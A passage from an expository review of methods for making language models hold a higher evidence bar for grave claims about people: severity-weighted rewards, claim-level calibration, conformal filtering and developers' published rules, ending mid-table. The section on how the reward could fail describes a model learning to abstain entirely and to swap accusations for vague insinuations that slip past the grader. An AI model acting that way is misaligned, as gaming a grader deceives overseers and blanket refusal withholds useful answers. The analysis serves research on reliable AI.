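Several groups have tried to train one model that takes its standard of evidence from the prompt. They did so because sending questions about crime to a strict copy of the model and everything else to a lenient copy fails when a single answer covers both crime and other subjects, as in a biography.

Mohamadi and colleagues drew a penalty at random for each mathematics problem (0, 1, 2, 5 or 10) and stated it in the prompt. The trained model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the range, compared with a difference of 34 points among the separately trained copies. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five penalties, did slightly better than the adjustable one, which suggests that the adjustable model had mostly learned a single compromise. A penalty of 3.6 corresponds to a confidence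 bar of 78%. If a developer penalised false claims about convictions heavily and false claims about birthplaces lightly, a model could learn a similar compromise, with a bar far too low for convictions and needlessly high for birthplaces.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with bars drawn from anywhere between 0% and 100%. The model's refusals barely depended on the bar in the prompt, and it refused too often even when mistakes carried no penalty. Moon's fine-tuned model, which learned its two training bars but not the rule connecting them, had a milder form of the same problem.

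The way GRPO scales scores explains at least part of this. After subtracting the group's average, it divides each score by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In the tuner's group of six wrong towns and two abstentions, a penalty of 1 gives each abstention +1.73 and each wrong town −0.58, and a penalty of 99 gives exactly the same numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens in every group with only two kinds of outcome. The penalty's size affects the scaled scores only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. This is a problem for anyone who wants to penalize false claims about convictions more than false claims about birthplaces, because the most common training method can remove the difference without warning.

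He and colleagues dropped the division. They also began training with the full penalties and gradually scaled down the largest ones, which otherwise made training unstable. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model does respond to the prompt. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, its average abstention rate over eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%.

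So a single model can learn an adjustable bar, though this one still missed the 90% target by nine points. On a version of SimpleQA, where it could answer only about 5% of the questions correctly, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 points. A model with 30 billion parameters fell short by 37. Questions about the tuner are much more like SimpleQA questions than mathematics problems.

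The division can't be the whole explanation either. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that leaves it out, and their adjustable model still responded weakly.

### Letting something else decide

Wu and colleagues got better results when they trained the model to state a confidence with each answer and had a program, rather than the model, compare that confidence with the bar. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that outcome. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one given at 10% scores −0.01. The model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right.

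Some of this skill carried over from mathematics to factual questions. Given one right and one wrong SimpleQA answer, the trained model was more confident in the right one about 70% of the time, compared with 56% before training and 84% for GPT-5.

Wu and colleagues also had the model give a separate confidence for each step of its solution. This would suit a biography, since a program could require 99% confidence for the conviction and 60% for the birthplace. But they trained these confidences according to whether the final answer to the problem was right, and a biography has no final answer.

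The most careful comparison of the two approaches is *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, by Juan Terven and colleagues. They started from Qwen3-14B and tested it on 2,000 TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. They used reinforcement learning to train some copies to answer or abstain according to a threshold in the prompt. For the other approach, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of its answers, marked right or wrong. The selector estimates the chance that an answer is right, and a program releases the answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

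They scored everything at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used. The table gives averages over the two.

| | TriviaQA: coverage | Wrong, of answers | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Wrong, of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 28–46% | 22–31% | −0.027 to 0.009 | 10–23% | 49–59% | −0.077 to −0.023 |
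| Filter using the model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector released more answers than the confidence filter on TriviaQA, and fewer of them were wrong. The gain appeared in all three training runs. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released two answers out of 2,000. The selector released 20.9% of the 2,000, and 11.3% of those it released were wrong, within the 15% that the threshold allows.

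Reinforcement learning did much better than stating the threshold in the prompt, but none of the four versions matched the confidence filter, which takes little compute, on TriviaQA. Terven and colleagues varied how many replies the program compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or several, and whether the penalty followed the threshold or stayed fixed. None of these changes gave a consistent gain. Making the penalty follow the threshold raised the score by 0.036 on average, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and it lowered the score in one of the three runs. When the threshold in the prompt went up, coverage fell by about two points in the models trained with a fixed penalty, as it did in the others. So the varying penalty may have taught the models nothing about thresholds that the prompt didn't already convey.

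This doesn't rule out reinforcement learning. The experiment was small, and Terven and colleagues point out a difficulty with their own reward. If every sampled reply is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all the scores equally, and subtracting the average cancels the change. A model that kept answering questions about the tuner would learn little from a stricter threshold until it happened to abstain.

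The NQ-Open results are discouraging. The selector ranked answers better than the model's own confidence did, but a system that never answered would have outscored it. At the 85% threshold, the selector released only 4.3% of its answers, and a third of those were wrong. The grading program explains some of this, because it accepted only answers that matched a list. A reviewer, helped by ChatGPT, checked 150 replies and found 40 right ones that the program had marked wrong. Correcting these barely changed the TriviaQA gain and raised the selector's NQ-Open score only to −0.004.

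With a selector, the developer can raise the threshold only for claims about criminal convictions, without retraining anything. But like Moon's filter, the selector transferred poorly even from one set of trivia questions to another, so it would need a large number of true and false claims about crime to learn from.

### Penalties weighted by severity

All of these experiments apply the same penalty to a false answer whatever it says, unless the prompt sets a different one. Training on preferences, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, can have the same limitation. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) labels each reply true or false and applies one fixed margin between them. This method cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, but it gives the same weight to naming Sydney as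 the capital of Australia as to naming the wrong man as a murderer.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) weights errors by severity when training a model to write long descriptions of images. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each description with a reference description, lists the differences, checks each one against the image, and gives every error one of three severity levels. The reward falls as the weighted errors add up.

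| Weights, mild to severe | Hallucinations per image | Missing facts per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With the steepest weights, the model made 0.86 fewer hallucinations per image and left out 0.43 more facts, which is one more omission for every two hallucinations avoided. That is a decent tradeoff for describing pictures of objects such as awnings and chairs. Whether it is a good one for writing about real people, such as swimming coaches, depends on which facts the model leaves out.

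The reward formula divides by the largest weight, so a severe error gets the same penalty in every row of the table, and steeper weights only lower the penalty for mild errors. That would explain why omissions increased, if the judge tended to rate them as mild. The table also counts all hallucinations together, so it doesn't show whether severe ones fell more than the rest. Even the steepest weights penalize a severe error only twice as much as a mild one, whereas the earlier example gave a false conviction 99 times the weight of a true one.

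These studies used trivia, mathematics, logic puzzles, medical exam questions and images. None trained a model on grave claims about people. The sketch below shows how such training could work, with numbers chosen for illustration.

### A reward for biographies

The researchers invent the people, as in the experiment on severity proposed earlier. They write a folder of documents about each one, some reliable and some not, and the model writes a short biography from it. Each true claim scores 1 point and each omission scores 0. A false birthplace or workplace loses 1 point, which sets the bar for including one at a 50% chance of being true. A false conviction loses 99 points, which raises the bar to 99%.

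Suppose the folder for a piano tuner supports three claims to different degrees. The table gives the average score for including each one.

| Claim | Chance it is true | Every error costs 1 | Every error costs 99 | Cost depends on severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in Leeds | 80% | +0.6 | −19 | +0.6 |
| Learned his trade in Newark | 60% | +0.2 | −39 | +0.2 |
| Served eight months for fraud | 90% | +0.8 | −9 | −9 |

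If every error carries a penalty of 1, the claim about prison earns the model more reward than anything else it could write, and if every error carries a penalty of 99, the model does best by writing nothing. Only the unequal penalties in the last column lead to a biography that includes Leeds and Newark and leaves out the fraud.

The right incentive doesn't guarantee that training will produce the best behavior. Suppose the fraud conviction is false and the other two claims are true, and the model writes four drafts: one with all three claims, one with Leeds and Newark, one with only Leeds, and a blank one. They score −97, 2, 1 and 0. After the program subtracts the average, the scores are −73.5, 25.5, 24.5 and 23.5. Training then makes the draft with the false conviction much less likely, as it should. But it reinforces the blank draft almost as strongly as the best one, because the 2-point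 difference between them is small next to the 99-point penalty.

One remedy is to shrink both scores for convictions a hundredfold, to 0.01 for a true one and −0.99 for a false one, which keeps the bar at 99%. The adjusted scores become roughly 0, 1, 0 and −1, and the model learns that a useful biography is better than a blank one. But it learns much more slowly that the accusation was a mistake, because that draft gets almost no push in either direction. He et al. met the same trade-off. When they scaled down the large penalties from the start, their model failed to distinguish between the bars. Starting with large penalties and shrinking them later, as they did, might work here too.

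### How the reward could fail

The most likely failure is that the model refuses to answer at all. In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model stop answering. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how this can happen to a model that is still improving. A small model began with 70% accuracy on school mathematics. With a penalty that set the bar at 75%, it kept answering 94% of the problems, because its accuracy passed 75% early in training. With the bar at 90%, its accuracy reached 77% to 80%, and it then stopped answering within 80 training steps. It might have improved further if it had kept attempting problems, but a model that only abstains gets no more practice. Questions about the convictions of obscure people are harder than school mathematics and the bar is higher, so this failure is probably more likely there.

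Vague insinuation is harder to notice. Suppose the model replaces the prison sentence with "he left the trade for a while in 2014 after some trouble over money". A grader looking for false convictions finds none and treats any error as minor. If each version has a 90% chance of being true, the flat accusation scores −9 and the insinuation +0.8, so the training would teach the model to insinuate. *ClaimDiff-RL* penalises vagueness by counting phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" beyond an allowance of one per 90 words, but the sentence about the tuner contains no such phrase. A better grader would judge the sentence by what an ordinary reader would conclude from it, roughly as a libel court does, and penalise the insinuation as heavily as the accusation it suggests.

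This training depends on how accurately the grader judges severity. Random mistakes lower the bar only slightly. If the grader labels one in ten false claims of a criminal conviction as minor, the average penalty falls from 99 to about 89, and the bar falls from 99% to 98.9%. But if it makes a systematic mistake, such as always treating "struck off" (barred from a profession) as minor, the bar for that claim falls to 50%, and training rewards the model for making the claim whenever it is more likely true than not.

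The grader's mistakes about whether a claim is true are worse still, because the large penalty multiplies them. If the grader wrongly marks just 1% of true convictions as false, then stating a conviction that is certainly true earns 0.99 points and loses 0.99, so it averages zero. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, human experts found that 87% of the judge's labels for individual claims were right. If a grader marked 13% of true convictions as false, stating one would score −12 on average even when the model was certain of it, and the model would learn never to mention any. Such a grader would also have trouble with obscure people, because it would have little to check claims against. When the *ClaimDiff-RL* judge had no reference description, it found 0.97 hallucinations per image instead of 1.52. If the people are invented, the researchers can at least give the grader all the facts about them.

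Even with a perfect grader, a model may learn to stay silent about well-documented crimes. Suppose that ten of every thousand invented people have convictions that their folders prove beyond doubt. Never mentioning a conviction loses the model ten points over a thousand biographies, whereas a single false accusation loses it 99. The model can therefore easily learn to leave out every conviction, which would leave the parent knowing nothing about the coach.

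Deducting 20 points for each omitted conviction would fix that, but by the earlier formula, doing so everywhere lowers the bar to 82.5%. It would be better to penalize the omission only when the folder holds proof, such as the court's judgment, and the question calls for mentioning the conviction. The bar for thin evidence then stays at 99%, and the model loses points for omitting a conviction that is plainly documented. Without the condition about the question, the model might also give the coach's criminal record to a parent who asked only what time the pool opens.

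## Measuring calibration separately for grave claims

Every method so far compares a probability with a bar, so it protects the piano tuner only if the probabilities are accurate for claims like the one about him. Good calibration on average doesn't show that they are accurate for those claims. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims at 90% confidence.

| | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
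| Ordinary | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Grave | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A developer who looks only at the bottom row sees perfect calibration, although almost half of the grave claims are false. This can also happen at 99% confidence. If ten of 1,000 such claims are false, and nine of those ten are among 50 grave claims, overall calibration is again perfect, but only 82% of the grave claims are true.

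Those numbers are invented, but *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a real case. Among a small open model's answers to computer security questions, those with a predicted 70% to 80% chance of being right had an average prediction of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But where the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest. The researchers had already calibrated the predictions by topic, so checking each topic separately would not have revealed the problem.

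Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for pockets of miscalibration in 12 models on four tests, without choosing the groups in advance. In 18 of the 48 model-test combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least six percentage points higher than the overall error, and that region held 41% of the questions on average. In several model families, calibration was more uneven in larger models. Their method averages over neighbouring questions, so it might miss a category as small as one claim in twenty. But developers don't need such a method to find grave claims, because they can list them beforehand.

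Neither study tested claims about crime. But the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models are too confident on average. This overconfidence could be worse for claims about convictions if training text mentions private people mostly in court reports.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A single confidence figure for a whole biography is little use to the tuner, because the biography can be mostly right and still contain the false conviction. The remedy starts by splitting the answer into single claims. A program labels each one by type (crime, illness, birthplace) and by person (private or public, living or dead), and estimates how likely it is to be true. It then corrects that estimate using the track record of the group and applies the group's own bar. With the figures above, the tuner's biography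 comes out like this:

| Claim | Estimate | Corrected | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in Leeds | 90% | 92% | 50% | Keep |
| Learned his trade in Newark | 90% | 92% | 50% | Keep |
| Went to prison for fraud | 90% | 52% | 99% | Leave out |

The correction that lowers the last estimate to 52% is based on how many such claims proved true, and it would have raised the estimate if 97% of them had. This differs from lowering a probability because a claim is harmful, which would be a mistake.

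In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) built much of this sequence, but without the groups. A model answers a question several times, and a second model splits the main answer into self-contained claims of at most 15 words. Each claim's score combines how many of the other answers contain it with a verifier's rating of its credibility. The program then corrects the scores using questions with known answers. On trivia, GPT-4o's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.6 percentage points with this method, compared with 9.6 with a standard correction applied to whole answers.

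The method failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around misconceptions and false premises. GPT-4o's gap there was 41 points, compared with 12 for the standard correction, because the model confidently made false claims and the scores reflected its confidence. A suspicious landlord might well ask a question of this kind, such as "Why did the piano tuner go to prison?" Abbasli and colleagues conclude that such questions need outside evidence or active cross-examination.

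Splitting an answer into claims can also do harm. "Police arrested him and released him without charge" contains the claim "police arrested him", which is true but much more damaging by itself. A filter that keeps a conviction and deletes the successful appeal makes a fair answer misleading. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that claims depend strongly on one another, and that using a language model to repair a filtered answer can reintroduce fabrications. A person's criminal status and any later developments should therefore count as one claim.

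### Calibrating overlapping groups

Correcting each group separately is harder when a claim belongs to more than one. The claim about the tuner, for example, alleges a crime, concerns a private person and might appear in an answer written in English. Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles such overlaps by requiring calibration at every confidence level within every group on a list.

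The usual algorithm finds the group and confidence level with the largest weighted error, which is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy multiplied by the share of all claims affected. It replaces that confidence with the observed accuracy, then repeats until the errors are small. In the opening example, the weighted error is 0.05 × 0.38² = 0.0072 for grave claims and 0.95 × 0.02² = 0.0004 for ordinary ones, so the algorithm corrects the grave claims first.

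However, the formal guarantee is weak for rare groups. Under Fedorova and colleagues' definition, a group's average squared gap may be as large as α, a tolerance the developer chooses, divided by the group's share of all claims. With α at 0.01 and grave claims at 5% of the total, the limit is 0.2. The actual squared gap is 0.38², or 0.14, so the uncorrected model already passes. To hold the gap for grave claims to one percentage point, the developer would have to set α at 0.000005 or check that group directly.

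Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, were the first to apply multicalibration to claims from long answers. They had two small, now outdated models write biographies of 8,541 public figures, and sorted the people into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as sex. In one setting, a standard correction left an average squared error 263 times higher in the worst group than overall, which means a typical gap of about 24 percentage points in that group and 1.5 points overall. A correction that took the groups into account reduced the worst gap to about 8 points and slightly improved the overall figure.

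Fedorova and colleagues extended the approach to groups based on features of a model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses doubt or revises an earlier statement. Adding these to the topic groups reduced the predictions' average squared error by 4.5% to 15% on four sets of questions. For claims about people, a useful group might be answers whose reasoning mentions someone else with the same name, though nobody seems to have tried this.

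Calibration may also need to be measured separately for each language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that a model's last layer of processing gives the best-calibrated confidence in English, but a somewhat earlier layer does better in nearly all other languages. A correction fitted in English may therefore be wrong for a question about the same person in Norwegian.

### Deleting doubtful claims

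Conformal methods give a guarantee about the whole answer. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the basic version, which Mohri and Hashimoto published in 2024. A developer collects answers whose claims someone has marked true or false. For each answer, a program finds the lowest confidence threshold that would remove every false claim. With 99 answers and a target of 80%, it sorts the thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 80th. After filtering at that threshold, a new answer has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claims, even if the confidence scores are poor, provided that the new question comes from the same source as the original 99.

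Researchers on this subject call that chance "coverage". The term is confusing because it doesn't refer to how many questions a model answers, and even an empty answer counts as a success.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, applied one threshold to Gemma 3 12B's answers on eight subjects, with a target of 80% of answers free of false claims. After filtering, the share was 88% for films, 75% for biographies and 65% for artworks. Biographies reached 80% with a separate threshold for each subject, and also with an adaptive threshold that adjusts to the question without knowing its subject. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also improved reliability within subgroups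 by letting the threshold vary with features of the question.

Calibration also depends on how well known the person is. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted biographies by page views. A single threshold with a target of 80% achieved 85% for the most-viewed people but 74% for the least-viewed, so someone like the tuner would get the weakest protection.

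Their own method sets a threshold for each group and combines the scores of three models. It ranks the claims from most to least likely and multiplies the probabilities down the list, stopping when the product falls below the threshold. Three claims at 99%, 95% and 90%, for example, have a product of about 85%. This keeps far more of each biography than a single threshold does:

| Target for error-free answers | Claims kept, single threshold | Claims kept, Noh and colleagues |
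|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 43% |
| 90% | 1% | 25% |
| 95% | 1% | 13% |

Even the better method deletes seven of every eight claims at a 95% target, and a grave claim needs 99%. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for models that search in several steps, where a stricter target can leave an empty answer. Rubashevskii and colleagues' adaptive filter removed 81% of the correct claims in Gemma's answers to reach a target of only 80%. The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, but *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) stresses that how many claims survive depends critically on the scores.

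Most of that deletion is unnecessary if the aim is to prevent false accusations, because developers can choose what counts as a failure. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, allowed up to three false claims per biography so that they could keep at least 80% of the text. That allowance would be bad for the tuner, since one of the three could be the fraud conviction. A developer could instead count only false grave claims as failures and keep the details about Leeds and Newark.

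If one biography in a hundred contains a grave claim, a model that invents every such claim still meets a 99% target, because the other 99 biographies automatically count as successes. The developer therefore has to set the threshold using only answers that contain grave claims. None of the studies above did this, since they grouped answers by subject, fame or personal attributes rather than by how harmful a claim would be.

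The guarantee also fails when the new questions are harder than the old ones. Noh and colleagues set their thresholds on easier medical questions and tested them on harder ones, where only 65% to 77% of answers were error-free, against a target of 80%. A developer might easily make the same mistake by calibrating on politicians, whose records are easy to check, and then answering questions about piano tuners. Reweighting the old questions to resemble the new ones helped in most cases but requires a sample of the new ones.

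### How many grave claims to check

All of these corrections need grave claims that somebody has checked, and a bar of 99% needs a lot of them. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n independent claims is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence, of about

e = 3/n

After 300 error-free claims, the bound is 1%. After 50, it is 6%.

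A single error among the checked claims raises the number needed for a 1% bound to about 473, and two errors raise it to about 628. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 claims, so even a good model may not meet the bound with a sample of that size.

The conformal method requires only 99 labelled answers for a 99% target, but its guarantee is an average over all the sets of 99 that the developer might have drawn. With the particular set the developer has, the chance that the failure rate exceeds 1% can be as high as 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. It takes 299 answers to bring that chance below 5%, which matches the 3/n rule.

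Four kinds of grave claim, three degrees of fame and five languages make 60 groups, which need 18,000 checked claims at 300 per group. If only one claim in twenty is grave, a developer who samples ordinary output would have to go through 360,000 claims to find that many, and more if some groups are rare. Asking the model directly about people's crimes would produce grave claims faster, but the sample would no longer resemble everyday use. A set of 300 claims about 30 people, or from one court's database, also provides less evidence than 300 unrelated claims.

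The checking also has to be more accurate than the model. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark claims true or false and had people review 40 of its labels. GPT-4o made some mistakes, but even if all 40 labels had been correct, its true error rate could plausibly have been as high as about 7%. A check like that is reasonable for research on an 80% target but far too imprecise to certify 99%. Court records can settle some claims about convictions, but the developer may have no lawful way to check claims about illness.

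One of Liu and Wu's methods needs less data because it adds one adjustment for each group a claim belongs to. The 60 combinations above would need only 12 adjustments (four for the kind of claim, three for fame and five for language). The method assumes that these effects add up, so it could miss a problem specific to, for example, suicide claims about obscure people in one language. It is a good way to improve the estimates, but certifying a combination still takes about 300 checked claims from that combination. A developer with a limited budget would probably have to certify a few broad groups and withhold grave claims outside them unless the model has found a reliable source.

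### Counting severe errors

Estimating the number of severe errors from the number of mild ones would take much less work, just as seismologists estimate how often large earthquakes occur from the number of small ones. Wang (2026) tried this in *ERRORQUAKE* with 21 open models on 10,000 questions in eight fields, including law, history and biology. AI judges scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in half-point steps.

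| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor imprecision | Wrong middle name |
| 2 | Moderate error | Wrong country of origin |
| 3 | Major error | Wrong person credited with an event |
| 4 | Major fabrication | Invented court case |

Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many errors of 3 or more it would make on hard ones. The predictions were too low by more than a factor of 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models, and within that factor for the other four. A developer who used errors about birthplaces to estimate how often a model falsely claims that someone was convicted of a crime could also underestimate the rate.

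Wang also found that models with almost equal accuracy can differ about tenfold in their rate of catastrophic errors, which are errors with a severity score of 3 or more. Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 55.8% of questions and Mistral Small 24B on 56.4%, but Gemma made 371 catastrophic errors and Mistral made 41. When Wang used scores based on human ratings, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different distributions of severity. With AI judges alone, 31 pairs did.

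Figures for the most extreme errors are much less certain. On a subset of about 4,000 questions, several models made no errors that scored 4, but by the 3/n rule, their true rate of such errors could still be as high as 750 per million.

Wang's models are open and mostly small by current standards. There is a little evidence that newer models show the same pattern. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested four models on 31 prompts about Saudi dialect and culture. GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors but did not get the highest score, partly because some of its errors were severe.

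The *ERRORQUAKE* scale measures how wrong or fabricated an answer is, not how much harm it could do. Naming the wrong person as the winner of a chess final and naming the wrong person as a murderer both fit the description of a 3. An invented book scores 4, while writing "convicted" instead of "charged" might score only 1 or 2. We therefore can't read the tenfold difference as a difference in false accusations. It does mean that a developer who compares two models by accuracy alone may pick the one with far worse errors.

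### Who decides how severe an error is

Wang had three experts score 519 answers on the same scale. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for a single expert's score and 0.85 for the average of all three. For AI judges, it was 0.37 for a single judge's score and 0.55 for the average of two.

The AI judges also exaggerated. A manual check of 340 answers they had scored as 2 found that about a third were correct or nearly correct. Their mistakes included marking down a correct answer for its caveats, which can penalize a model for being careful about the tuner.

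Exaggeration would matter less if the judges caught every severe error, because people could then review the answers they flagged. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught every answer that an expert scored 3 or more, but the reported percentages imply that there were only two such answers, alongside seven false alarms. Two answers are too few to reliably estimate how many severe errors a judge would miss.

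Agreement among AI judges can also be misleading. *HALAS* (2026), a study of speech recognition, had GPT-4o mini sort errors into minor, moderate and severe five times, and the runs agreed well. That shows the model is consistent, but its ratings could still differ from everyone else's. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), for example, people rated errors about colour 20 points lower than the study's baseline type of error, while GPT-4o rated the two about the same.

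Sorting claims into fixed categories may work better than scoring their severity. Wang's three experts also classified each error by its cause, such as faulty recall or fabrication. They agreed more closely on the cause (0.83) than on the severity score (about 0.65), although the two statistics aren't strictly comparable. Raters can probably decide whether a sentence accuses someone of a crime more easily than they can decide whether the accusation deserves a severity score of 2.5 or 3.

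Categories lose information. When Wang reduced the nine-point scale to five levels, the ranking of the models by severity changed almost completely. But a fixed bar for each category doesn't depend on such a ranking. Some cases will still be borderline, such as whether "he spent the spring in rehab" is a claim about illness, but the developer can settle those in advance and write the answers down.

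## Developers' written rules and tests with real names

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. These rules would be a natural place for a list of categories of grave claims that also settles the borderline cases. *SpecEval* (2025) describes two styles of rulebook. OpenAI had written a detailed specification with examples of good and bad replies, while Anthropic trained its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles. Both companies have since revised their documents.

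### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes a risk close to the piano tuner's problem. It lists "execution errors", in which a model understands a task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. One example is a wrong dose of medication. The other is sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person", which social media may then amplify.

That list is in an overview written mainly for human readers. The instructions to the model come later, and the one on expressing uncertainty doesn't fit the tuner's case well. OpenAI asks for more caution when the stakes are high, but it measures the stakes by the consequences "to the user" of relying on a wrong answer. A landlord who turns away an honest tenant loses almost nothing, so a model that took this literally would treat his question as low-stakes. The extra caution is also mostly clearer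 hedging. A model could follow the guidance by saying "I think he went to prison for fraud", and the tuner could still lose the flat.

The instruction on accuracy is better. A model that lacks confidence should look up the answer, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. OpenAI says this is especially important when an error could do real-world harm, and refers back to the list that includes damaging claims about people. That amounts to a higher bar for grave claims, though OpenAI gives no numerical threshold or list of categories.

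A model should also leave out uncertain details that aren't essential to the answer, such as a doubtful claim that the tuner served a prison sentence when someone asks about his career. This rule doesn't protect him if the landlord asks whether he has a criminal record, because the claim is then essential to the answer.

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This rightly puts silence above a hedged false accusation. But the ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another. It establishes only that L and G are positive in the formula L/(L + G), so the bar could still be 1% or 99%.

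One of OpenAI's worked examples could teach the wrong habit. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI approves a reply that mentions reports of a motive and adds that neither company has confirmed it, and marks a reply that only calls it all speculation as a violation. That is sensible for a takeover, but a model following the same pattern for the tuner would write "there are reports that he went to prison, though no official source has confirmed this".

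### Which rules a user can override

OpenAI also gives each rule a level of authority. The advice on expressing uncertainty is at the lowest level, where context alone can override it. The truthfulness rule ranks higher, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override it. A landlord who writes "yes or no, please" might therefore remove the hedge without meaning to.

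Nobody can override the privacy rule, which requires a model to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. The rule probably protects the tuner more than anything in the passages on accuracy does, because it applies whether or not the claim is true. It should work particularly well for claims about illness. Its effect on claims about crime is less clear, since OpenAI makes privacy depend partly on context, and the swimming coach's conviction may be public record.

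Staying silent can conflict with OpenAI's honesty rule, which treats deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie by omission. Suppose the evidence makes it 97% likely that the coach was convicted, and the bar is 99%. A model that leaves out the conviction withholds something that would certainly change the parent's understanding. Referring the parent to an official background check would reduce the conflict.

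OpenAI wants a model to refuse to reveal confidential instructions in the same way whether or not the user has guessed them correctly, so that the refusal doesn't give away the answer. The same practice would suit accusations against real people.

Later revisions seem to have changed little here. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the December 2025 update mainly added rules for teenagers. The August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That should help with questions like "Why did the piano tuner go to prison?", but neither announcement mentions a stricter standard for damaging claims about people.

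OpenAI also treats the rules as a target. It usually writes them up to three months ahead of what its models do, and accepts that the models don't yet follow them fully. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how far the models fall short. The tests cover as many of the rules as possible with a small number of examples, so they can't show that false accusations are rarer than 1%, because that would take about 300 error-free cases.

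### Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. When an action might do harm, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, including harm to people outside the conversation. These considerations make up the evidential bar, and they apply to the tuner as well as the landlord. When Claude helps a journalist, Anthropic also wants it to source and check facts as an exemplary journalist would.

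But the constitution has no separate standard for accusations or reports of death, so Claude has to judge how serious each claim is. The experiments with stated penalties give a reason to doubt that it will do this reliably, since many models responded only weakly to the penalty even when it was in the prompt.

Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the instructions it places before a conversation. In 2024 these told Claude to warn users that it might hallucinate when they asked about a very obscure person or topic, the sort that appears only once or twice on the internet. This matches the theory of why models make things up about people who are rarely written about. But the warning was the same for a doubtful birthplace as for a doubtful criminal conviction, and the user still saw the claim.

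Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rule out factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. This applies a stricter standard to errors that could do severe harm, but it leaves out reputation and grief. A false claim that the tuner has a conviction might qualify as financial harm if the tuner lost a flat because of it, but a false report that someone's son has died might not qualify.

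xAI's published instructions for its Grok chatbot in July 2025 told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided they were "well substantiated". This asks for good evidence, but because a claim is politically sensitive, not because it could hurt someone. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids people to use them to create defamatory content. The landlord hasn't broken that rule, because he asked an honest question and the model invented the crime.

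| Developer | Most relevant rule | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
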